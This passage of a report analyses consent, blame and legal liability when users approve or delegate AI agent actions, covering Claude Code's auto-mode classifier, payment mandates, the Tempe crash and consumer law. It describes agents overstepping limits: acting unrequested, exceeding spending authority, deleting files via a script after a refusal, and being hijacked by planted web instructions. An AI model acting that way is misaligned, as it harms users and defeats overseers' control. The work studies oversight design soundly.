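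How much consent remains depends on the action. If the employee asks the agent to convert ten drawings to another format, her request permits the conversion with or without a prompt. But if the agent decides on its own to email the drawings to a supplier, only a prompt would have given her the chance to refuse, and auto mode removes that prompt unless the classifier objects. The company may still be right that this default makes her safer on the whole, but that wouldn't mean she agreed to the email.

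An employer may choose auto mode for its employees. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its staff. An employer can consent to risks to its own files, but its decision isn't evidence of what any particular employee understood or wanted.

### Whether agreeing to a delegate covers each act

Faden and Beauchamp describe a patient who authorises a physician to make every decision about his treatment. Their example suggests that a user who chooses auto mode after reading how it works can consent to whatever the classifier allows. She knows it will make mistakes and accepts that risk in return for fewer interruptions. Requiring her to approve each act as well would deny her that choice.

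Dougherty's example of a surprise that turns out to be a punch suggests a limit to what a user consents to when she delegates approvals to a classifier. She probably has edits, tests and installations in mind. She has hardly agreed to have a confidential report published just because the classifier didn't block it.

On the first view, the classifier's verdict creates permission, so the user has consented to every action it allows. On the second, the verdict is only evidence of permission and can be wrong, so an action it allows may still be unauthorised. Anthropic's design fits the second view better. The classifier looks for permission in the user's messages and treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. Anthropic also counts the 17% as misses, which makes sense only if the classifier can allow actions that the user hasn't authorised.

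On this view, the user who chose auto mode consented to a procedure and to the risk that it would fail, but not to each action that resulted from a failure. She can consent to that risk only if she has a rough idea of how large it is. She learns more about its size from being told that auto mode missed about one in six real cases of overreach than from a warning that it "does not guarantee safety."

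The comparison with a physician also has limits. A patient can question his physician, who owes him duties. With a classifier, any duties to the user fall on the company that supplies it, and that company usually also supplies the agent under review.

### Payment mandates

Companies are more cautious about letting a model approve spending. Anthropic's Claude Duet is an assistant that watches a user's accounts and takes on tasks unprompted. It can make purchases through digital wallets but needs the user's approval for sensitive actions, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. Inc. Russia reports that Duet shows the user each payment, message, signature or deletion and waits for her consent. Duet won't trade securities or transfer money between accounts even if she approves.

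A user who is asleep or in a meeting can't approve a purchase when the agent needs to make it. A signed payment mandate lets her authorise the purchase in advance without giving the agent general permission to spend. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digital document that states what the agent may buy and on what conditions. The user signs it cryptographically, so anyone who receives it can check that she signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

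In the protocol's first version, a user who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket, with its items and price. A user who will be away signs a mandate for what she intends to buy, with an expiry date and limits on matters such as price and timing. For the trip to the customer's plant, the employee might sign a mandate, expiring at noon on Friday, for one refundable return flight that costs up to €400 and arrives before ten on Tuesday.

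A mandate to book one flight for under €400 is far narrower than Yan's rule for "spending money", where 31 of 35 people chose "ask". A person who won't let an agent spend freely may well authorise the flight, because she can picture nearly everything the mandate covers and knows the most she can lose. If the agent pays €450 or books a day late, it has exceeded the mandate, and the seller or the bank can detect this without guessing what she wanted.

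The agent can still choose badly within the limits. A flight for €395 with two changes and a night in an airport complies with the employee's mandate, though she would have refused it. She could add more conditions, but each makes the mandate longer and more likely to rule out a flight she would have liked. The shopping agent also writes the description of what she wants, and she may sign it without noticing that "refundable" is missing. Her signature proves that she approved the text, but she may have done so without reading it.

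Someone also has to enforce the limits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) quotes advice that a business dealing with a purchasing agent should verify the buyer's identity, establish the agent's spending authority, and monitor whether the agent stays within it. A signed mandate gives the business a record to check against. Its expiry date also protects the user, because an "allow" rule for spending lasts until she removes it, while her permission to buy the flight ends on Friday even if she forgets about it.

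## How an approval moves moral responsibility

A signed mandate or a logged keystroke shows who approved an action, but not whether that person deserves blame if the action does harm. Suppose the employee approves the deletion of "old_exports" and her colleague loses the only copies of his drawings. Her approval helped cause the loss, but whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and could control.

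### Knowledge and control

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility include two conditions. The control condition requires that a person could have affected the outcome through something she was free to do or not do. The knowledge condition requires that she understood enough about her situation. A driver whose brakes fail without warning normally doesn't deserve blame for the collision, because she sees it coming but can't prevent it. A nurse who injects a mislabelled drug normally doesn't deserve blame either, because she controls the injection but doesn't know what is in the syringe.

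The employee seems to meet the control condition easily for this one command, because the harness holds it back until she answers. But refusing may not protect the files, because the agent could then delete them through a script that an earlier rule allows.

Knowledge is harder to judge. She knew that a directory would disappear, but perhaps not that it contained drawings. Her ignorance is a good excuse if the prompt showed only the directory's name, but a poor one if the prompt listed the drawings and she didn't read it.

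Philosophers use the term "tracing" for holding a person responsible now because of something she chose earlier with knowledge and control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink. Similarly, if the employee decides at two o'clock to approve everything until the job is finished, she is responsible for a thoughtless click at five. Tracing also applies to companies. A designer who decided to show users two hundred prompts in an afternoon made an earlier choice too, and probably knew more about its likely effects than the users did.

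### What an effective check requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build a test of human oversight from similar conditions. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
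- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the risk and how to avert it
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

They define moral responsibility as causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

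On this account, a user who means well but can't oversee the agent effectively isn't morally responsible for the harm she lets through. A company that relies on approvals therefore can't consistently claim both that its users are unable to catch dangerous commands and that approving those commands makes the users responsible.

Anthropic's testers approved nearly all the dangerous commands that came late in a session. Some users surely could catch such commands and don't bother, as a company might argue, but when nearly everyone fails, the task itself is a more likely explanation than individual laziness. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which they count as a loss of self-control.

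They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Unlike an option that is merely unattractive, a pseudo-option gives a person no causal power. The employee can still prevent a deletion if refusing means an hour of manual sorting, but not if the agent will find another way to delete the files whatever she answers.

The employee's intentions may not fit the role either. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also check the hiring software for unfairness. These duties can conflict, and so can the employee's wish for a tidy folder and her role as a checker. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, suggests that people are more likely to have fitting intentions when their work is motivating and satisfying. It is hard to make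 answering a permission prompt satisfying, because the user's satisfaction comes from finishing the task, which the prompt delays.

Holding people accountable for their decisions can make them more attentive, but it can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers may let bad outputs through if they must file a report whenever they override a system. Approvals often have the same imbalance, because an employee who refuses and holds up a job may have to explain why to her manager, but nobody asks her to explain an approval until something goes wrong.

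### The driver in Tempe

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, whether by accident or by design.

One of her cases is the first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. On 18 March 2018, shortly before ten at night, a Volvo that Uber had converted for its tests was travelling at 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the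 final seconds, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* summarises its findings. The full report by NTSB gives this sequence:

- About 6 seconds before the impact, Vasquez looked down.
- At 5.6 seconds, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
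- At 1.2 seconds, it determined that a collision was imminent and beyond what its braking could prevent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften a collision, and relied on the driver to act.
- About 1 second before the impact, Vasquez looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also stopped putting a second employee in the car. It could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did.

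The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against this complacency.

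Vasquez was the only one to face criminal charges. Soon after the crash, as Elish recounts, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge the company. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car, and the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

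The two sides also disagreed about what had distracted her. Authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

Vasquez does not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone perfectly, because she had more control than it suggests. She knew she was supposed to watch the road, and an attentive driver could probably have helped. If she chose to watch a show, tracing makes her responsible even though she didn't see Herzberg in time. Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports, and withdrew its test cars from Arizona.

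Still, the case shows that a person can be at fault and also be blamed for the failures of others. A second employee or a working emergency brake could have compensated for Vasquez's inattention. Uber chose to do without both, and it had much more time to consider that choice than she had to react.

Elish contrasts such cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. In two of her other cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, the automated system worked largely as its designers intended, which made the operators look like the faulty part.

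When a user approves a deletion, the harness has asked for permission, and it then records the answer and runs exactly the command it displayed. To anyone who reads the log later, the user's approval will be the only step that looks like a mistake.

### How an approving user differs from the driver

A 2015 proposal by Tesla is closer to a permission prompt than Vasquez's job was. As Elish describes it, the car would change lanes by itself only after the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal. The car would choose the manoeuvre, and the driver would approve it and remain responsible.

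Like Vasquez, an employee who supervises an agent watches a system that is usually right, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. Both also leave a record, on video or in a log, that shows their own lapses more clearly than the system designers' decisions.

But the employee has much more time than Vasquez had, because a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. She could spend ten minutes inspecting the directory first, so a careless yes is harder to excuse. The prompt also alerts her that a decision is due, whereas the car never alerted Vasquez. The alert is less useful if the same prompt appears before every harmless command, because she then can't tell from it that this command is different.

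The employee also chose the task and benefits from it, whereas Vasquez chose neither the route nor the software. Someone who starts a risky process for her own purposes plausibly owes others more care than a person hired to watch it. If the employee knows that colleagues store work in the folder and tells the agent to "clear out anything old", that instruction may be careless whatever the wording of a later prompt.

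Benefiting from an agent's work can justify expecting more care from a person, but it doesn't mean she knows what she is approving. The employee gains from a tidy folder whether or not the prompt mentions the drawings. The product company also benefits, and it decided what the prompt would show. The employee may have had little choice about using the agent if her employer requires it. Unlike Vasquez, whose whole job was to watch the road, she was hired to design pumps and may never have been trained to supervise software.

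### Feeling responsible with one option left

A permission prompt usually offers one action and a way to refuse it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of options affects people's sense of their own responsibility. The 274 people in the analysis each supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights in which it ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions. A simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

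The AI never greyed out the correct action in the first nine flights. In the last flight, every available action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

People with one option felt less morally responsible than people in each of the groups with two, four or six options. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but in the detailed results, ratings of the AI's responsibility differed significantly between the groups with one option and six.

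Restricting people to one action also made them faster and more accurate, as expected when the AI has already found the right answer. With two or four options, they were no more accurate than with six, so the restriction improved accuracy only when it left them with almost nothing to decide.

The group with one option rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions, or roughly 3%. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was a pseudo-option because it did nothing to save the drone, so the low rate doesn't show that participants had stopped thinking. Refusing a deletion, by contrast, normally leaves the files in place. A user who answers a permission prompt therefore has more of a choice than these participants had, and might feel more responsible.

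How responsible people feel isn't a reliable guide to how responsible they are. The participants were not drone experts, and nothing real was at stake. A designer could also make users feel responsible by adding a second button that makes no useful difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, and add that it would be unreasonable to hold a person responsible if an AI left her with one suitable and one unsuitable action. But the feeling may affect behavior. A user who feels that the agent has already made the decision has less reason to check it, even if other people later treat the decision as hers.

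### How observers divide the blame

Who ends up in a moral crumple zone also depends on how other people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US to rate, from 0 to 100, how much each party was to blame in stories where someone loses money because an AI or a person hacks bank accounts. The stories varied in who set the goal and who chose the method.

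| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| An AI sets its own goal and decides to hack accounts | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack accounts | 94 | 25 |

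Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, but they still gave a blame score of 50 to a user who had only made an innocent request for money. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to disobey than a person.

In a fourth experiment with 160 people, the researchers added the AI's developer to the stories. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite finding in testing that it could attack banks. In the other, the user gave an innocent instruction and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions.

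Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user, most clearly when her instruction was innocent, but hardly changed ratings of the AI. Ratings of the developer for causality and blame were similar whether or not the user had criminal intentions. This suggests that people don't automatically see one party as less guilty because another is guilty, although the developer's actions also differed between the versions.

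When a fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, blame for the user who had innocently asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Her actions were the same, so how much participants blamed her depended partly on how much of the AI system the story described. A news report about a deleted folder may mention the employee who clicked yes but not the team that designed the prompt. If real observers react like these participants, they will blame the employee more than they would after reading a fuller account.

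Neither study measured blame after a user approved a harmful step. In the hacking stories, the AI never asks the user to approve its plan, and the people who supervised the drone answered questions about a crash they had been involved in themselves. A user who approves a harmful step falls somewhere between the user who ordered the crime and the user who only asked for money, because the AI chooses the method and the user allows it.

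Observers might well treat her like the user who gave the order. In these experiments, people put most of the blame on whoever seemed to act knowingly and on purpose, and an approval in a log looks like a deliberate act. If the prompt contained a command she couldn't read, observers would be wrong to see her approval that way. A future experiment could vary what the prompt revealed and how many prompts came before it, and ask observers to assign blame.

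### Who is responsible after a yes

Two versions of the same loss help to compare the main views. In the informed version, the employee opens "old_exports", sees her colleague's drawings and approves the deletion because she assumes he has finished with them. In the reflexive version, the prompt shows only the directory name. It is her fortieth prompt that afternoon, and she approves it in under a second without reading it.

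On one view, the approver is responsible because she had the power to stop the action. This fits the informed version well, since she knew what she was deleting and whose work it was, and she could have asked him first. The agent's suggestion is a poor excuse, just as a human assistant's would be.

The view is much less convincing for the version in which she approves by reflex. She could have refused, but she knew of no reason to. A defender of the view can reply that she should have looked, just as people who operate dangerous machines can't excuse themselves by closing their eyes. That reply has some force if she knew that colleagues used the folder. But it shows only that she was careless, which is a lesser fault than knowingly destroying someone's work. It also depends on whether a reasonable person would still have been reading the prompts by the fortieth one.

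Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, several people can be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions. In the informed version, the employee is responsible for her decision. The company may also be responsible if, for example, it could easily have moved the files to a recycle bin but chose permanent deletion. Her fault doesn't cancel the company's, because neither fault made the other unavoidable.

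In the reflexive version, the company's share of the responsibility may well be larger than hers. A company that has measured how rarely users catch dangerous commands knows that many approvals provide no real check, and it can change the prompts. So it may meet the knowledge and control conditions for this kind of failure better than the user does, even though it knew nothing about this particular folder.

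Each party may blame someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that assigning responsibility becomes harder as systems become more complex. But the difficulty is mainly in finding out what each party did, and it doesn't justify putting all the blame on the person whose action is easiest to find.

**Someone can take responsibility.** A third view starts from the possibility that nobody is responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines can't, in principle, predict what those machines will do, and so can't be morally responsible for it. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society faces a "responsibility gap".

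Approval requests can close this gap. The employee can't predict everything an agent might do over an afternoon, but a good prompt tells her what the agent is about to do next. In the informed version, she understands the act and permits it, so there is no gap. In the reflexive version, she approves without gaining the knowledge that Matthias says operators lack. The gap remains, and it is harder to see because the log now contains her name.

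Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can close them by choice. He compares taking responsibility to giving consent, since in both cases a person would change a moral relationship just by communicating that she is changing it. He rejects the proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He thinks people can instead make themselves answerable for the harm, before or after it happens.

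Being answerable means owing others an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. After the deletion she approved by reflex, the employee might tell her colleague, "I set the agent to work on that folder, so I should deal with this." Saying so seems admirable and gives him someone to turn to, but it doesn't make an understandable lapse a serious wrong.

Taking responsibility, like consenting, requires a person to know that she is doing it, so accidentally pressing Enter does neither. If she approves a deletion just to get rid of a prompt, she hasn't volunteered to answer for the result. If she understands what she is approving, she is already responsible for the result, so taking responsibility adds little beyond a clear commitment to answer for it.

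The company could also make itself answerable, and it is often better placed to do so. The employee can explain why she approved the deletion, but not why the agent proposed it or why the prompt left out the files. If she alone takes responsibility, her colleague gets only part of the explanation he deserves.

Kiener later moved away from the idea of a gap, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible. This is close to the view that responsibility is shared, and it fits most approvals better than Matthias's gap does, because someone chose the task, someone designed the prompt, and someone decided that a yes would be enough to run the command. Matthias may still be right about harms that none of these people could have anticipated.

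### Whom a request serves

A request serves the user when it concerns something she knows or has a right to decide, and when her answer changes what happens. Suppose an agent asks an employee, "These two price lists have the same name. Which one should I keep?" This meets both conditions because she knows which list is current and the agent needs her answer to do the job properly. If she chooses the wrong one after a fair chance to compare them, it is reasonable to hold her responsible.

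By contrast, the prompt "This command may have unintended effects. Continue?" doesn't tell her what the effects might be, and the company probably knows more about the risk than she does. Her approval adds no information to the decision and mainly creates a record that she agreed.

One way to tell such requests apart is to ask whether the company would still want an answer if it couldn't record who gave it. It would still need to know which price list to keep, but it would have much less reason to show a vague warning that nearly everyone accepts. This test isn't perfect, because even a vague warning occasionally makes someone stop and look, and a record can help the company find out what went wrong.

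Nobody has to intend this result. A cautious developer may add a prompt after each incident until there are so many that users stop reading them. A model may ask for approval only because its training rewarded asking. The company becomes more responsible once it learns that users rarely catch problems and still treats their approval as a review. Anthropic responded to such evidence by making a classifier the default reviewer. This removes many of users' chances to refuse, but it also means nobody can blame them for approving actions they were never asked about.

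A firm investigating a lost folder needs more than the word "approved". A useful log would record the prompt as the user saw it, the facts the agent had found but left out of the prompt, how many prompts came earlier in the session, and how long she took to answer. The firm could then tell whether she had ten minutes and a list of her colleague's drawings, or only a directory name.

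## Accepting responsibility in dialogs, contracts and law

It takes effort to work out from a log who was at fault, and it may turn out to be the company. A company can try to settle the question before anything goes wrong by asking the user to accept responsibility, either in a dialog or in the terms she agrees to when she opens her account. How much her acceptance protects the company depends partly on laws that she and the company can't override by agreement.

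### A warning that normally appears once

Claude Code's warning dialog for the mode that skips permission checks explicitly asks users to accept responsibility. According to Anthropic, when a user accepts, the software records this by setting one entry in their settings file to "true".

According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, that entry is a true-or-false value, so it can't hold her name, the date or the text she saw. She or an organisation that manages its employees' settings can also set it to "true" without opening the dialog, but an untrusted project she downloads can't. If her employer sets the entry for everyone, she could work in this mode for a year without anyone asking her to accept anything, and the entry would be evidence of her employer's decision, not hers.

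If the user saw the dialog, it is better evidence that she was warned than that she consented to any particular loss. Anthropic advises people to use the mode only in isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine, where the agent can't cause damage. A user who knows this and runs the mode on the laptop that holds her only copies of a customer's drawings has taken a known risk, but she hasn't agreed to lose the drawings.

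Claude Code still asks about a few deletions in this mode, such as deleting her home directory. In a terminal, it refuses to make these deletions if she doesn't answer within two minutes. A single yes from months earlier covers nearly everything else.

### What the providers' terms put on the user

The dialog may add little to the contract, because the user has usually already agreed to broader terms. Those terms depend on how she gets access. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms to those who use it through its API or a Team or Enterprise plan.

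Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use "Actions" to mean what the service does on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. The terms do not distinguish between actions she approved and actions she never heard about, so clicking yes on a permission prompt does not change her responsibility under this clause.

Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is hard to follow for a deletion in auto mode, which Anthropic made the default, because the user may find out only afterwards. It is sensible advice for a summary, which someone can check before using it.

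She uses the service at her own risk and without warranties. As far as the law allows, the American version caps the total Anthropic might owe her at the greater of six months' fees or $100. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, even if the agent destroyed ten years of photographs. She also promises to indemnify Anthropic, covering its losses and legal costs, if someone else brings a claim arising from her use of the service.

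Consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have a contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary. It has the same clause on responsibility for actions and a similar cap in euros, but its section on liability contains no promise to indemnify the company. Anthropic also accepts that it can't limit its liability where the law forbids this, including liability for breaching the consumer's right to a service that is fit for purpose and as described. The terms forbid business use, so an employee who uses a personal plan for work can't count on these protections.

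OpenAI and Google take a broadly similar approach. Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept duties such as loyalty and care, compared four consumer AI products, including one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It classed all four as "implicit risk allocation" and found that paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI's consumer terms of January 2026 allocate the risks of using the model's output and of relying on it for professional advice. Anthropic's clause addresses agents more directly because it covers the software's actions as well as its written output.

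OpenAI's agreement with business customers also contains a clause denying that the agreement creates an agency relationship. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and owes them duties such as loyalty. Such clauses are routine between companies and usually concern the companies themselves, so this one may not settle what OpenAI owes a customer whose software agent goes wrong.

### What a clause can and cannot do

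A contract clause can determine which party pays for a loss, and a record of acceptance can prove that the user had notice of the risk. For online terms, American courts generally look for a reasonably conspicuous notice and an unambiguous sign of agreement, the test a federal appeals court applied in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A dialog that the user must answer before the program starts has a good chance of passing this test, much better than a notice that appears once at the top of a terminal session.

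Her contract doesn't bind the colleague who lost his drawings, but it can affect who ends up paying for his loss. If he sued Anthropic and won, the indemnity in the American terms could let the company recover the money from her.

Her own position is also less clear if she uses the firm's Team plan, because the firm is then Anthropic's customer, and an employee who clicks through a warning may not become a party to a contract. Whether the firm can make her pay for a mistake at work depends on employment law, which often protects employees from liability for ordinary carelessness.

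A user also can't give permission on behalf of a website's owner. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that could shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argued that the agent had the same permissions as the customer who sent it. Amazon objected that it hadn't authorised the agent, even if the customer had.

Some laws override a contract even between the people who signed it. California, where Anthropic is based, doesn't enforce contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, an unfair standard term doesn't bind a consumer.

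Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the colleague sued in California, neither the company nor the employee could use that defence, though both could still dispute causation, foreseeability and each other's share of the fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares.

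### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The directive counts software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

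Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company therefore can't make a dangerous agent safe by adding a warning dialog, though the warning may affect how much safety people can reasonably expect.

If the user carelessly approves a deletion and a defect makes the damage worse, a court may still reduce or refuse her compensation. If the files belong to someone else, her carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes their owner, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from her.

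The directive covers only certain losses, and only people, not companies, can claim for them:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

The firm's "old_exports" directory falls outside the last category. According to the preamble, data with both private and professional uses does too. A family's photographs would qualify, although there may be no loss to compensate if the owner can restore them from a backup at no cost. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the directive.

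People with other losses have to rely on contract, data protection law or national rules on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Contracts that agents make

In the United States, the main rules on contracts made by software predate language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as an automated means of initiating an action or responding to electronic records, in whole or in part, without an individual's review or action.

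Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or saw the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by taking an action that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the transaction. The drafters' commentary treats the software as a tool, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the result. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

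Approval matters less to the airline or shop than to the user. If she approves a purchase, she has arguably made the contract herself, but she may be bound even if her agent buys without asking, because she chose to use it.

Section 10 lets a buyer avoid some orders made by mistake. Suppose she types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a shop's automated website. She can avoid the order if the website gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also promptly tell the shop about the mistake, return the goods or follow the shop's reasonable instructions, and not have benefited from the goods. A shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can display the order and ask her to confirm it. That step can end her right to avoid the order because it gives her a chance to correct the error.

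Section 10 is poorly suited to AI agents because it covers errors that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. If the user's own agent enters 100, it isn't obvious that the user has made an error. The shop may also show a confirmation page that only her agent sees, and it is uncertain whether this gives her an opportunity to correct the error. Her lawyer could argue that she made the error herself by approving the wrong quantity, and that the shop never gave her a chance to correct it. Her approval would then help her case, but courts might well reply that her agent's approval prompt had given her that chance.

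### An agent with access to a bank account

Separate rules determine whether the user can get her money back from her bank. Regulation E, which implements a federal law on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits her losses from unauthorised transfers. If someone steals her debit card and she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she normally loses no more than $50. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise the limit. No agreement can waive her rights under the law.

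A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that that person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when the person exceeds the authority she gave. If she lends her card to a friend to withdraw $20 and he takes $500, she bears the whole loss.

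An AI agent that has her login details resembles this friend, but it isn't legally a person. One could treat the agent as her tool, so that she initiated the transfer herself, or say that she gave access to the company that runs the agent. Either way, if she allowed the agent to spend $20 and it spent $500, she would probably bear the loss, although she never consented to most of it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent is hijacked. If a web page contains planted instructions that make the agent send money to a thief, the consumer can argue that the thief initiated the transfer without her authority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency behind Regulation E, has long treated transfers as unauthorised when a thief tricks a consumer into revealing her login details and then uses them. Here, though, the thief tricked the agent and never obtained the details. The bank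 can reply that the consumer gave account access to the software that made the payment.

A user who stops trusting an agent should therefore tell her bank as well as change the agent's settings. If a court treats the agent's company as someone she gave access to, her notice to the bank ends the exclusion for later transfers. A signed payment mandate would also help prove what she had authorised, but under Regulation E the bank's liability doesn't depend on the mandate's limits.

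### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

The article mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes has no such duty.

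These rules wouldn't cover most of the requests in this report's examples. A coding agent or a travel assistant isn't normally high-risk, but an agent that filters job applications usually is. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

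Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that requiring awareness of automation bias is not enough, and that focusing on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. The trial of Anthropic's prompts supports their argument. A company could tell all its users about automation bias and still show each of them two hundred nearly identical prompts in an afternoon. The duty to make oversight effective might require the company to do more, but Article 14 does not set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

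### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then do harm, because having a human involved makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for it.

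Green proposes putting the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process. Under a comparable rule for permission prompts, a company would have to measure how often users catch dangerous commands before it could rely on them to do so. Anthropic measured this, but only after relying on prompts for some time, and it judged the results itself.

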